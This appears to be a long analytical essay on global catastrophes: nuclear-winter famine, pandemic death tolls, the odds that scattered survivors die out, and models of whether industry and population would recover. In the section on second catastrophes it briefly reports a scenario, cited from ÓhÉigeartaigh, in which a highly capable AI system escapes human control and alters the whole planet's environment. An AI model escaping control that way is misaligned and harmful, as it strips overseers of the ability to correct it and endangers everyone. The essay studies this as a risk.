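Saving more people would require food sources that the study leaves out. Farmers could switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and factories could make sugar from plant fibre or protein from methane-eating microbes. People could also eat mushrooms, seaweed and insects. Xia's team thinks such foods could save lives if production were already running, but doubts that people could make all the changes in time for the second year. The study also omits several things that would make the famine worse, including killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

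The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) researches these foods. According to a comment on Rodriguez's analysis, ALLFED has found cold-tolerant crops that could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter. They now grow mostly far from the tropics, so seed would have to be shipped in, and a breakdown of trade could prevent that too.

### How a pandemic differs

An engineered pandemic would kill people without destroying their equipment. The death toll would depend on how lethal the disease is, how far it spreads, and whether healthy people keep supplying food, water and power, so estimating it doesn't require settling disputes about soot.

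A commenter on Rodriguez's analysis argued that industrial society would not collapse if a pandemic killed half of humanity, because the survivors would have twice as much farmland, fuel and machinery each. They could abandon the worse half of the farms and power stations. By the commenter's estimate, producing food and energy takes up about 15% of the world economy, and most of that goes on luxuries such as meat. Another commenter replied that frightened workers would stay at home and essential industries would stop. This commenter had looked into whether soldiers could replace the workers and concluded that they could not. The first argument shows that enough people and machines would be left, but not that people would turn up to work during a plague. Past epidemics offer only partial guidance on that. The Black Death didn't reduce the food produced per survivor, but most medieval households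 grew much of their own food.

### What a death toll leaves out

A count of deaths omits injury, bereavement, violence and lost decades of development. Xia's team roughly measures hunger by separating countries where people could keep up their normal activity from those where they would lose weight. The Academies' committee reviewed social and economic effects without modelling them. Rodriguez expects a "truly terrible period of widespread suffering" after a nuclear winter, but estimates only how many people would survive it. None of the three estimates the total suffering.

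In a rough calculation, if the 5.3 billion people who starve in the largest war would each have lived another 40 years, their deaths take away 212 billion years of life. If the 1.4 billion others spend ten years with half their former quality of life, they lose the equivalent of 7 billion years, or about 3% as much. That loss would be a third as large as the loss from the deaths if the hardship lasted a century for a population of the same size. Suffering would also make up a larger share of the harm for anyone who thinks a month of starving to death is far worse than a month of life lost. Counting only deaths is therefore a fairly small error if the suffering is brief and no worse than the loss of good years, but may be a very large one otherwise.

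### Could the survivors all die?

The studies of nuclear winter don't follow what happens to the survivors, perhaps a billion people. Comparing such a war with extinction also requires estimating the chance that those people would die out. Rodriguez examined three cases to assess whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government) for more than six months.

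| Case | Alive after the initial catastrophe | Damage | Alive after the fighting and hunger that follow | Her judgment of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Half of humanity dies, as in a pandemic | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | 10 million to 100 million | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 2. 90% die, as in a large nuclear war | 800 million | Major damage and severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
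| 3. 99.99% die, as in a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | Extensive damage and temporary cooling | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

One reader of the analysis takes "very unlikely" to mean between 1% and 10%, and another puts the remaining doubt across the cases at 1% to 30%. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the initial catastrophe leaves somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors.

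Her main reason is that humanity needs very few people to carry on. She puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000, provided they can reach one another and include enough of both sexes. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of some inherited diseases, but the population still grew. In the third case, if the survivors were scattered in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another.

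Survivors would also have a "grace period", Rodriguez's term for the time when they could live on supplies left in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks while they learned to farm or fish. Its length would depend mostly on the number of survivors. For 4 billion survivors, she estimated several months to a year. In a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she gave much lower estimates for the same case, under a week for everything and a week or two for grain.

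The discrepancy greatly affects the death toll but hardly changes the risk of extinction. Food that lasts 4 billion people one week would last 800,000 people 96 years, or 43 years if the war destroyed 55% of it, as Rodriguez assumes. Most of it would spoil long before so few people could eat it, so spoilage determines how long the food would last a small population. Rodriguez expects the grace period in the third case to last from several years to decades.

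A bigger worry is that survivors would lack the skills to feed themselves. Rodriguez describes European expeditions whose fit and well-equipped members starved in places where local people were thriving. The Franklin expedition, for instance, lost more than a hundred men in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. She answers that one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Others would have matches, knives, tarpaulins and written instructions, and she found nearly all the knowledge those explorers had lacked in a popular survival handbook. Fallout would add to the deaths, but she estimates that a war with today's arsenals would make at most 7.5% of the northern hemisphere's land lethal to adults.

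Rodriguez calls the work a first step, and she researched many of its inputs only briefly. She spent two or three hours on farming during a nuclear winter, about the same on radiation, and one or two on conflict. The conclusion is more reliable than the inputs because it requires only a few hundred people to succeed somewhere. How much more reliable depends on whether the groups of survivors would fail independently or together.

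### When every group has to fail

If there are N groups, each has a probability p of dying out, and what happens to one has no effect on the others, the chance that all of them die out is

P = p^N

If the 800,000 survivors of the third case are divided into 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all 80 fail is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. Rodriguez considers 90% the most pessimistic figure she could accept. At 99%, the chance of extinction is 45%. If the survivors are instead divided into 800 groups of 1,000, and each group's chance of failing is still 99%, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 3,100, though it is hard to believe that a group of 1,000 would be no more fragile than a group of 10,000.

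The formula assumes that the groups' fates are independent. Rodriguez argues that this would be roughly true because survivors would be far apart and travel little, so an epidemic or drought in one region would not reach the rest. She acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, that survivors everywhere might share the same shock and distrust, and that any such correlation makes her figures too low. One can calculate the size of this error by keeping each group's overall chance of failure at 90% and changing only how their fates are linked.

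| How the fates of the 80 groups are linked | Chance that all 80 die out |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02% |
| A 5% chance of a shock that kills every group, otherwise independent | 5% |
| An even chance of harsh conditions everywhere (each group's risk is 99%) or milder ones (81%) | 22% |
| All groups share a single fate | 90% |

In the second row, nearly all of the risk comes from the shared shock. If its probability is c, and each group's risk without it is q, the chance of extinction is

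P = c + (1 − c) × q^N

When N is large and q is well below 1, the second term is close to zero, so extinction is about as likely as the shock. In the third row, no event kills everybody, but extinction is still about a thousand times more likely than if the groups' fates were independent, because the groups face the same uncertain conditions.

The calculation gives a very low probability that every group dies out mainly because it assumes the groups' fates are independent. A better estimate would focus on what could affect every group at once, such as cooling more severe than the models predict, or a disease that persists in animals and keeps reaching new groups. For the same reason, Rodriguez worries most about a world where only one region, such as part of Australia, remains habitable, since a single disaster could then reach everyone.

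A commenter found a separate flaw in the calculations for the two milder cases, which start with everyone who survives the initial catastrophe even though Rodriguez expects most of those people to die in the struggle over food. In the first case, 4 billion people in groups of a million make 4,000 groups, and even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, there would be almost no chance that all of them did. If fighting had already cut the total to 50 million, there would be 50 groups, and the same risk would give a 61% chance of extinction. Rodriguez would reply that 99% is far too high for a group of a million people, and she is surely right. But then her confidence rests on a judgment about how hardy large groups are, and the arithmetic adds little support.

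### A second catastrophe or a slow end

Rodriguez deliberately left out two routes to extinction: a second catastrophe after the first, and one in which humanity survives for centuries without regaining industry until something wipes it out.

Several commenters thought the first omission was serious because the weapons would still exist. Some groups might get nuclear or biological weapons working again before anyone had rebuilt treaties, law and order or a balance of power. After billions of deaths, many survivors would want revenge. Even groups that wanted peace might attack because each feared the other would attack first. One commenter suggested that a partial collapse could be more dangerous than a total one, since more survivors could still use such weapons.

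Rodriguez had already addressed part of this in her analysis, arguing that people who can barely feed themselves would have trouble launching a nuclear attack and that groups scattered across continents would be hard to target. This is a good argument for the first few years, but it weakens as the survivors recover, because the abilities they need to rebuild are also the ones they need to fight. Another commenter, who considered her estimates too pessimistic for today's weapons, thought the real danger of extinction would come from future wars with millions of nuclear warheads, large stocks of varied biological weapons and drones that hunt down survivors.

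When Wiblin and Harris raised both omissions in 2021, Rodriguez said that an unrelated disaster, such as a huge volcanic eruption, was exceedingly unlikely to strike in the decade after the first catastrophe. She responded to the possibility of a slow end by saying that she expected people to regain modern technology within a couple of thousand years at most, though this forecast has its own difficulties, and that humanity had already survived natural hazards for far longer. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. At that rate, the risk is at most 0.23% over 2,000 years and 1.1% over 10,000 years.

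Those risks are small, but the survivors might at first number only tens of thousands, and our ancestors' record may not apply to people who have just lost the systems they depended on. The estimate also covers only natural hazards. It excludes the second catastrophes the commenters had in mind, such as a war between recovering states or an engineered disease left over from the first war. Rodriguez also worried about a cycle in which humanity recovers, builds the same kinds of weapons and collapses again, until it eventually fails to recover.

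ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches similar conclusions in *Extinction of the human species* by surveying the literature hazard by hazard. Nuclear war seems unlikely to cause extinction directly, but it would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone. For engineered diseases, published judgments of the risk range from "extremely low" to Toby Ord's 1 in 30 this century. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a combination of disasters is a more plausible route to extinction than any one alone, though extinction would still be very hard to bring about. Unlike Rodriguez, he treats these interactions as central, but he gives no probability for them because the scenarios are too complex to estimate with confidence.

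The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply that extinction would follow 1.9% of nuclear catastrophes (superforecasters) or 6.9% (nuclear experts). The forecasters were considering any war that killed more than a tenth of humanity, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 1% to 10% that a reader attributed to Rodriguez's second case, which starts with 90% dead. If one in five of the forecasters' catastrophes were that severe, and all the extinctions came from those, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 9% chance of extinction after such a war, and the experts' figures 34%. The forecasts also covered the rest of the century, including any second war.

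Much of the reassurance in Rodriguez's analysis comes from the number and isolation of the survivors, which protect them only from dangers that don't follow them, such as a drought. The drones in the commenter's future war would follow them. In the scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh considers most directly linked to extinction, a highly capable AI system escapes human control and alters the environment of the whole planet, which would put every group at risk. This fits the superforecasters' view that an AI catastrophe is far more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction.

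## Estimating whether industrial civilisation would return

Humanity could survive a catastrophe and still never regain industry. Analysts have been estimating the chances of recovery since the early years of the nuclear arms race. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, included a table called "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", which matched the number of Americans killed in a war with the time the economy would need to recover.

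| Americans killed | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States then had about 180 million people, so the last row describes a war that kills nearly nine in ten of them. In every row, the recovery time is roughly half a year per million dead, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a separate calculation for each war.

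Kahn wanted to show that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post defending him, points out that the hundredfold range in recovery times was a reason to keep a war from spreading to cities. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), Kahn included long-term recuperation among the risks leaders would weigh before deciding to fight.

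Every row of the table ends in recovery. Kahn's case for recovery rested on assumptions he himself called optimistic. He assumed that the political situation after the war would be favourable, that survivors would patch up the damage and keep the economy running, that they would keep working much as before, and that the effects he had left out would not matter. He also thought that small towns and rural areas could rebuild the big cities. Nobody had yet proposed nuclear winter, so he made no allowance for years of failed harvests.

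One of his precedents was the Soviet Union in the Second World War. According to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), the Germans occupied an area with 40% of the Soviet population and industry, and the country lost a third of its wealth but rebuilt in six years. However, it still had a working government and two-thirds of its wealth. In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965), another RAND author, expected a period of hardship after a nuclear war but thought the historical record gave no grounds for pessimism about eventual recovery.

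Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was less confident in its 1979 report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*. OTA questioned whether the United States would ever again be an organised industrial power after an attack by thousands of warheads on cities, industry and military targets. It expected the economy to recover in the long run from an attack aimed only at nuclear forces. It also thought that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, provided they could organise themselves. More broadly, OTA found that the effects nobody can calculate in advance are at least as important as the ones analysts try to quantify, which directly contradicts the last of Kahn's assumptions.

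### What survivors would have to work with

These studies were about a single country, which might get help from abroad. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, considered a worldwide collapse in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks recovery is likely even if 99% of people die. The 80 million left would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have books, and crops and livestock that farmers had improved over thousands of years. Many buildings, tools and machines would also remain, and survivors could take the machines apart to learn how they worked.

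Some survivors would have useful skills. If 100,000 people practise a trade and 1% of them survive, 1,000 people can still teach it. But the US Office of Technology Assessment expected country people to be more likely than city people to survive a nuclear war, which would leave gaps in industrial and technical skills.

Ruined cities would supply metal. Smelting iron from ore takes a lot of fuel and some expertise, but a blacksmith can reheat and reshape a steel beam, so scrap could spare the first generations of survivors one of the hardest steps in rebuilding.

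In MacAskill's personal judgment, the chance of recovery is 95% or more with the natural resources that remain today, but below 90% if people first use up the easily accessible fossil fuels. This means that using up the fuel at least doubles the chance of failure, from no more than 5% to over 10%. Rodriguez also studied whether survivors would regain industry, but she has since labelled that research outdated and considers its conclusion too optimistic. She hasn't offered a new figure.

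### What they would be missing

The most familiar worry is energy. Making iron, glass, bricks and cement takes large amounts of heat, and the first industrial countries got much of it from coal near the surface. Miners have since removed a lot of that coal, and drillers have taken the oil that was easiest to reach. Much of what remains is deeper, and extracting it requires pumps, drills and steel, which take fuel to make.

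Lewis Dartnell, a British scientist, wrote *The Knowledge* (2014) as a manual for rebuilding civilisation. In a later essay he concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult". Survivors could build water wheels and windmills and burn charcoal, which some Brazilian ironworks still use. But charcoal requires forests, which compete with farms for land. Some large surface coal mines also remain, such as North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, which Rodriguez assumed would still have reserves. These would help people who lived nearby or could move coal over long distances.

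The quality of an energy source matters as well as the amount. If a source yields E units of energy for every unit spent on obtaining it, the share left over for everything else is

1 − 1/E

If a fuel yields 20 units of energy for each unit spent obtaining it, 95% of that energy is left for other uses. If the ratio falls to 5, 80% is left, and society would hardly notice the difference. If it falls by the same factor again, to 1.25, only 20% is left, and most of the economy would be busy getting energy. Whether poorer fuels would slow a recovery or stop it depends on how close their ratio is to that low end.

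Metals and fertiliser raise a similar problem because they become scattered, even though they aren't destroyed. Phosphorus washes off fields into the sea, and steel rusts. If each round of recycling loses 5% of the metal, half is gone after 13 or 14 rounds, or under 140 years for people who remelt their metal once a decade. Scrap is therefore a large but one-off supply for the first people who rebuild, and it shrinks if they take centuries to begin.

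Written instructions are also less useful than they seem. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, distinguish recognising a bicycle from knowing how to ride one. Much industrial skill is like knowing how to ride, and people learn it by working beside someone who already has it. Survivors who found a store of manuals might have to work out again what they meant, if they recognised them as useful at all.

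The climate would also differ from the unusually stable one in which farming spread, because the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air will keep warming the planet long after the soot of a nuclear winter has cleared. This would probably limit where survivors could farm more than whether they could farm at all. A very slow recovery would give forests time to regrow and much of the extra carbon dioxide time to leave the air, but by then the books would have rotted and most of the steel would have rusted away.

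Haydn Belfield, who studied these risks at Cambridge, concluded in a 2023 book chapter that a collapse from which humanity never recovers is unlikely, but that nobody can rule it out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. His conclusion about recovery seems fair given the evidence on energy, metals and skills, since each shortage has some substitute. The shortages are stronger evidence for a long delay than for permanent failure.

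### What past collapses show

Some past recoveries are encouraging. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and the population returned to its earlier level about two centuries later. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, some trains were running within days, and the city regained its former population within a decade. The city of Rome took far longer and didn't pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the western empire fell.

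In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, argues that recovery time depends on how complex a society was, how much it lost and what counts as having recovered. In a study he draws on, most population declines in early societies lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Societies that had suffered declines more often recovered faster, which is a little worrying because the modern world has experienced hardly any. Jehn estimates that a more complex society would take 500 to 2,000 years to recover.

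Survivors of a global collapse would have to rebuild without outside help, which none of these societies had to do. Hiroshima, for example, could draw on the rest of Japan. No disaster on record has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, and no society has lost an industrial economy and then rebuilt it alone. Some countries, such as China, have industrialised very quickly, but they could buy machines and learn methods from countries that had already industrialised. Only Britain industrialised without a model to copy, and it had plenty of shallow coal.

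Past collapses are also hard to learn from because historians disagree about why they happened. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, objects to explanations that pick one cause, such as drought, invasion or misrule. Most societies had already survived several droughts and invasions before the one that supposedly destroyed them, so an explanation also has to cover why they had become fragile. Without such an explanation, nobody can tell which features of a society help it to recover.

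Collapse is also hard to define. Roman quotes the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who defined it as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established complexity. The usual signs are the decline of central government, specialised work, trade and monumental building. But Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that some collapses left most people better off because they escaped taxes, forced labour and domination by a small elite. Skeletons suggest that people grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. In *The people's history of collapse*, Jehn adds that the written record comes mostly from emperors, nobles and other literate people, who had the most to lose.

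Kemp's finding means that some "dark ages" are poor evidence of how much people suffered. It is less reassuring about a future collapse, because most people today depend on distant farms, power stations and factories, whereas a Roman peasant could go on growing food after the tax collector stopped coming. Kemp considers the present global system fragile. His argument also suggests that recovery could be slow, since people who live better without a powerful state may not rush to rebuild one, and large-scale industry might not return until they do.

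### When one recovery isn't enough

Writers in the effective altruism movement have proposed models of the cycle that worried Rodriguez, in which humanity recovers and then collapses again. The models divide history into seven states and focus on whether humanity will ever reach a secure state, rather than whether it will recover.

| State | What it means | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Struggle for survival | The first years or decades after an extreme collapse | Extinction or preindustrial life |
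| Preindustrial | No industrial technology | Extinction or industry |
| Industrial | Factories, but no weapons that could bring down civilisation | Extinction or the time of perils |
| Time of perils | Such weapons exist, and humanity lacks self-sufficient settlements elsewhere | Extinction, a return to an earlier state, or several settled planets |
| Several planets | At least two settlements that could each carry on alone | Extinction, a return to an earlier state, or security |
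| Secure | Self-sufficient colonies around at least two stars | Nothing further |
| Extinct | Nobody is left | Nothing further |

In the simplest version, the chance of moving from one state to another never changes, so civilisation could collapse and recover any number of times with the same prospects each time. In a second version, the prospects can worsen with each collapse, because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to reach.

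Suppose a civilisation in the time of perils has an annual chance r of collapse or extinction and needs N years to reach security. If each new attempt takes f times as long as the one before, the chance that attempt number k succeeds is

s(k) = (1 − r)^(N × f^(k−1))

In one published example, r is 0.1% and the time of perils lasts 120 years. Humanity entered it in 1945 and has about 40 years to go, which gives a 96% chance of getting through. If a second civilisation took 1.4 times as long as the full 120 years, its chance would be 84%, and the collapse would have reduced humanity's prospects by 12%. If it took 16 times as long, its chance would be 15% and the reduction would be 84%. The guess about f therefore determines whether a collapse is a moderate setback or nearly as bad as extinction.

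That calculation leaves out the third and later attempts, and also the chance that survivors never get as far as a second. Both are easy to add. Suppose that

- civilisation needs 100 more years to reach security and faces a 0.3% risk of disaster each year;
- one disaster in ten causes extinction and the rest cause a collapse;
- survivors of a collapse have a 90% chance of regaining industry;
- each new attempt has half as much energy available as the last, and so takes twice as long.

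The chance of getting through is 74% on the first attempt, 55% on the second, 30% on the third, 9% on the fourth and under 1% on the fifth. Let V(k) be the chance of eventually reaching security for a civilisation that is starting attempt k. It either succeeds at once or has a disaster, avoids extinction, rebuilds and tries again:

V(k) = s(k) + (1 − s(k)) × 0.9 × 0.9 × V(k+1)

Working backwards from the last attempts, humanity's chance of eventually reaching security is 88% from the first civilisation and 68% from the second. If a collapse happened tomorrow, the survivors would have a 90% chance of getting as far as the second civilisation, and so a 61% chance of reaching security. If the future is worth something only when humanity reaches security, the long-run loss from the collapse is (88 − 61) / 88, or 0.31. The same method gives the losses for other assumptions.

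| Energy available to each new attempt | Annual risk 0.1% | Annual risk 0.3% | Annual risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| A quarter | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the loss is the 10% chance that survivors fail to regain industry. Considering only the chance of recovery will always give that answer. The lower rows show that it can be far too low if later civilisations are poorer and the time of perils is also dangerous. Even a setback well short of collapse slightly reduces humanity's prospects. If the annual risk of collapse is 0.2%, a depression that delays progress by ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a collapse. If a collapse would reduce humanity's prospects by 20%, the depression reduces them by 0.4%.

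The results also depend on the assumption that a civilisation with half the energy, which takes twice as long to reach security, faces the same risk each year. It might also build weapons more slowly. If the annual risk also halved, to 0.15%, the chance of getting through 200 years would be 74%, the same as in the first attempt, and the energy shortage would make no difference. Memories of the last collapse might make people more careful, while old warheads could make the next civilisation more dangerous from the start. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

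The length of the time of perils is just as uncertain. The argument is much weaker if advanced AI arrives within about a decade and either kills everyone or solves humanity's other problems. If AI brought security within 20 years instead of 100, and a later civilisation with half the energy could reach it in 40, the loss would fall from 0.31 to 0.12.

If resources limit later attempts to industrialise, a war that burns cities could do more lasting harm than a pandemic with the same death toll, because the pandemic would leave the metal and machines behind.

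### Simulating a thousand years

Blanco and colleagues built a simulation of repeated collapse, partly to estimate how often a distant civilisation would be detectable. They took ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years from earlier work, gave each its own settings, and ran each 200 times with small random variations.

In every run, a civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for years or decades before restarting with a fraction of its original stock, which the researchers call the recovery fraction. They measured the share of the 1,000 years in which the civilisation was active.

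| Scenario | Average number of collapses | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age; Out of Eden | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | None in about two-thirds of runs | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | About 1.5 | 91% |
| Ouroboros | About 2 | 87% |
| Restoration | About 7.5 | 57% |
| Living with the Land | About 6.6 | 38% |

The other three scenarios also collapsed in every run. One of them, an authoritarian state short of resources, collapsed nearly ten times per run on average.

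These results can be checked by hand. "Living with the Land" describes a low-impact society, but the society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years, restarts with 10% of the original stock, and uses that up in 24 years. Repeating this cycle to the end of the period gives 384 active years, which matches the simulated 38%. With a recovery fraction of 80% instead of 10%, each later active period would last 192 years, and the society would be active for 70% of the time.

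"Ouroboros", a society that rises and falls in cycles, shows the same pattern. Blanco and colleagues found three collapses in 1,000 years when the recovery fraction was 15% or less, two when it was between 20% and 50%, and one at 60%. The first collapse always comes after about 615 years because, in their equations, the fraction has no effect until a collapse has happened. This contradicts their statement that the highest fraction delays the first collapse. A higher fraction postpones the second one, eventually to beyond the end of the simulation.

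Across the seven scenarios that always collapsed, the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use generally made the most difference, except in a high-risk society, where random disasters mattered more. The researchers suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important as preventing disasters. That ranking depends partly on how far they varied each setting, which was 25-fold for resource use and eightfold for the recovery fraction. They chose the settings by judgment rather than by fitting them to data. The two scenarios that never collapsed could not have done so, because resource use and disasters were both set to zero.

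In the simulation, every collapsed society restarts on schedule and none dies out, so it can show how quickly a civilisation that always recovers would fall again, but not whether one would recover. The level of technology doesn't affect the restart, so a society that keeps a tenth of its technology is back as soon as one that keeps nine-tenths. The simulation therefore leaves out the dispute about books, skills and machines.

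In "Ouroboros", civilisation restarts with 35% of its original stock after every collapse, enough for about 215 years each time. If each later restart instead had 35% of the stock available at the previous one, the third period of activity would last only 75 years.

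## Estimating whether the population would grow back

Survivors could rebuild power stations and universities and still remain few, and Parfit's argument needs their numbers to recover as well as their industry.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the working paper behind their 2025 chapter, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) dispute Parfit's demographic assumptions. They accept his ethics for the sake of argument, including the total view, and also that nearly all lives lie in the far future. But they see no reason to assume that the population returns to its old path after every disaster that leaves survivors. Whether it does depends on how many children the survivors and their descendants have, and only one of the paper's three models predicts a full return.

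### What a donor's money buys

Alexandrie and Eden imagine policymakers who care only about people alive now, and a donor with a small budget who cares equally about everyone who will ever live. Let U be the expected number of present lives and W the expected number of present and future lives, each as a share of what it would be without a catastrophe. Both start at 1, and catastrophe i lowers them to U_i and W_i. Its probability depends on m_i, the money that policymakers spend on preventing it:

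p_i = C_i(m_i)

More money lowers the probability, but each extra million lowers it by less than the million before. Policymakers with a fixed budget will therefore move money between risks until the last dollar does equally well everywhere. If C_i′ is the change in probability from one more dollar, then for every catastrophe

C_i′(m_i) × (U_i − 1) = λ

where λ is the same number for all of them. The donor's benefit from a dollar spent on the same risk is C_i′(m_i) × (W_i − 1). Substituting λ / (U_i − 1) for C_i′ gives

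donor's benefit = λ × (1 − W_i) / (1 − U_i)

Since λ is constant, the donor should rank risks by the long-term value ratio, which is the proportion of lives lost to a catastrophe in the long run divided by the proportion lost in the short run. The donor doesn't need to know how likely each catastrophe is or how much prevention costs, because the policymakers' spending already reflects both.

Extinction lowers U and W to 0, so its ratio is 1/1, or 1. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity and leaves the long-run population 10% lower has a ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the policymakers' last million dollars saves 100 present lives in expectation, whichever risk they spend it on, it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 80 million or the risk of the smaller catastrophe by 1 in 40 million. The donor can reduce the risk of the smaller catastrophe by twice as much, but that catastrophe would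 eliminate only a tenth as much of the future, so the money does a fifth as much good as it would against extinction.

The ratio is easy to confuse with the long-run loss, which is only its numerator. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the population permanently a tenth smaller has a long-run loss of 0.1, so it is much less bad than extinction. Its ratio is still 1, because the same money would reduce its probability by ten times as much as it would reduce the probability of extinction.

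If the population does recover, the ratio can be tiny. Suppose half of humanity dies, the population recovers steadily over 500 years, and humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years at a constant size. The catastrophe removes about 0.0125% of all future lives. Dividing that by the half killed gives a ratio of 0.00025. The ratio also has an upper limit of 1 divided by the share of people killed, because a disaster can't remove more than the whole future. For Parfit's war, which kills 99% of people, that limit is 1.01.

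This assumes that policymakers have balanced their spending. If they spend less on a risk than even their own short-sighted standard would justify, a donor's money does more good there than the ratio indicates. The formula also does not work for any risk on which they spend nothing.

Spending rarely affects catastrophes of only one severity, either. Disease surveillance, for example, lowers the chance of pandemics of many sizes. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in a million and the risk of a pandemic that kills half of humanity by 10 in a million. Suppose also that this pandemic would again leave the long-run population 10% lower. The programme saves 2 millionths of all lives in the long run (1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1) and 6 millionths of present lives (1 × 1 + 10 × 0.5). The ratio of the first figure to the second is 0.33, whether the programme's backers call it extinction prevention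 or pandemic prevention. This overlap narrows the gap between the two causes but doesn't show which deserves more money. It also weakens the derivation, since policymakers can't balance their spending event by event if each dollar affects several events.

### Three models of family size

Some researchers think how many children people have depends largely on social norms. If couples want two children because everyone around them has two, the deaths of half of humanity won't change how many they want, and the population will stay at half of what it would have been. On this model, the ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.

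Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued in 1798 that natural resources limit population. In his model, if half the people die, each surviving farmer has twice as much land. Incomes rise, people can afford more children, and the population grows back to its old limit. Parfit's argument depends on this model. It fits medieval Europe's recovery from the Black Death reasonably well but fits modern countries badly, because birth rates have fallen while incomes have risen since the industrial revolution.

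Even in a Malthusian world, some other interventions can compete with preventing extinction. If farmland limits the population, permanently losing a tenth of the farmland permanently lowers the population by a tenth, so preventing that loss also has a ratio of 1. Alexandrie and Eden extend the point to space. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay in settling other galaxies puts another 0.00000002% of the reachable universe out of reach. They acknowledge that earlier studies generally found preventing extinction to be much more cost-effective than speeding up settlement.

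The third model comes from the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, who published it in the late 1980s. Parents care about their own consumption, c, the number of their children, n, and the wellbeing of each child, u′:

u = c^σ + α × n^(1−ε) × u′

Here α is the weight parents give to children, while σ and ε determine how quickly extra consumption and extra children lose their appeal. Without technological progress, each child costs

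a + b × w

where a is spending on goods, w is the parent's wage and b is the fraction of working time the child takes up, 16% in Alexandrie and Eden's version. After a plague, survivors own more wealth each, so they can afford more children. But labour is scarce and wages are higher, so time spent on children also costs them more income.

Using standard values for these quantities, Alexandrie and Eden find that the first effect is larger after small shocks and the second is larger after large ones. If a disaster kills less than about 13% of people, the population partly recovers. If it kills more, the loss grows over the generations and the ratio exceeds 1, peaking at just under 2.4 when about 35% of people die.

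A ratio of 2.4 at that point means a long-run population about 84% lower. If the population started at 8 billion, 5.2 billion people would survive the disaster, and their descendants would eventually number about 1.3 billion. If that decline took four generations, women would have about 1.4 children each. Japan has had a birth rate like that, but it is a lot to infer from a rise in wages. Alexandrie and Eden conclude only that some catastrophes might have a ratio above 1, and they caution against any stronger claim. Their calculation assumes no further technological progress and no limit from natural resources.

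### When a war destroys capital too

Their firmest result doesn't depend on those numbers. Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half the world's capital, meaning its factories, buildings and machines. Economists often assume constant returns to scale, so that halving every input halves output. With capital K and workers N,

F(K/2, N/2) = F(K, N) / 2

Each survivor then has as many machines as before, and the same wage and wealth, so nobody has an economic reason to have more or fewer children. The population stays 50% below its old path, and the ratio is 1.

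| Model | Half the people die, capital survives | Half the people and half the capital are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Population stays 50% lower; ratio 1 | Population stays 50% lower; ratio 1 |
| Malthusian | Full recovery; ratio near 0 | Full recovery if natural resources survive; ratio near 0 |
| Barro-Becker | Population falls further; ratio above 1 | Population stays 50% lower; ratio 1 |

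The bottom row implies, strangely, that destroying factories as well as killing people makes the long-run loss of population smaller. A pandemic that killed 35% of people would eventually leave 84% fewer people, while a war that destroyed 35% of both people and capital would leave only 35% fewer. The evidence on metals and machines suggested instead that wars do more lasting harm. But that evidence concerned whether industry would return at all, whereas the Barro-Becker model assumes a working economy, so the model is a poor guide to any disaster that stops factories from running.

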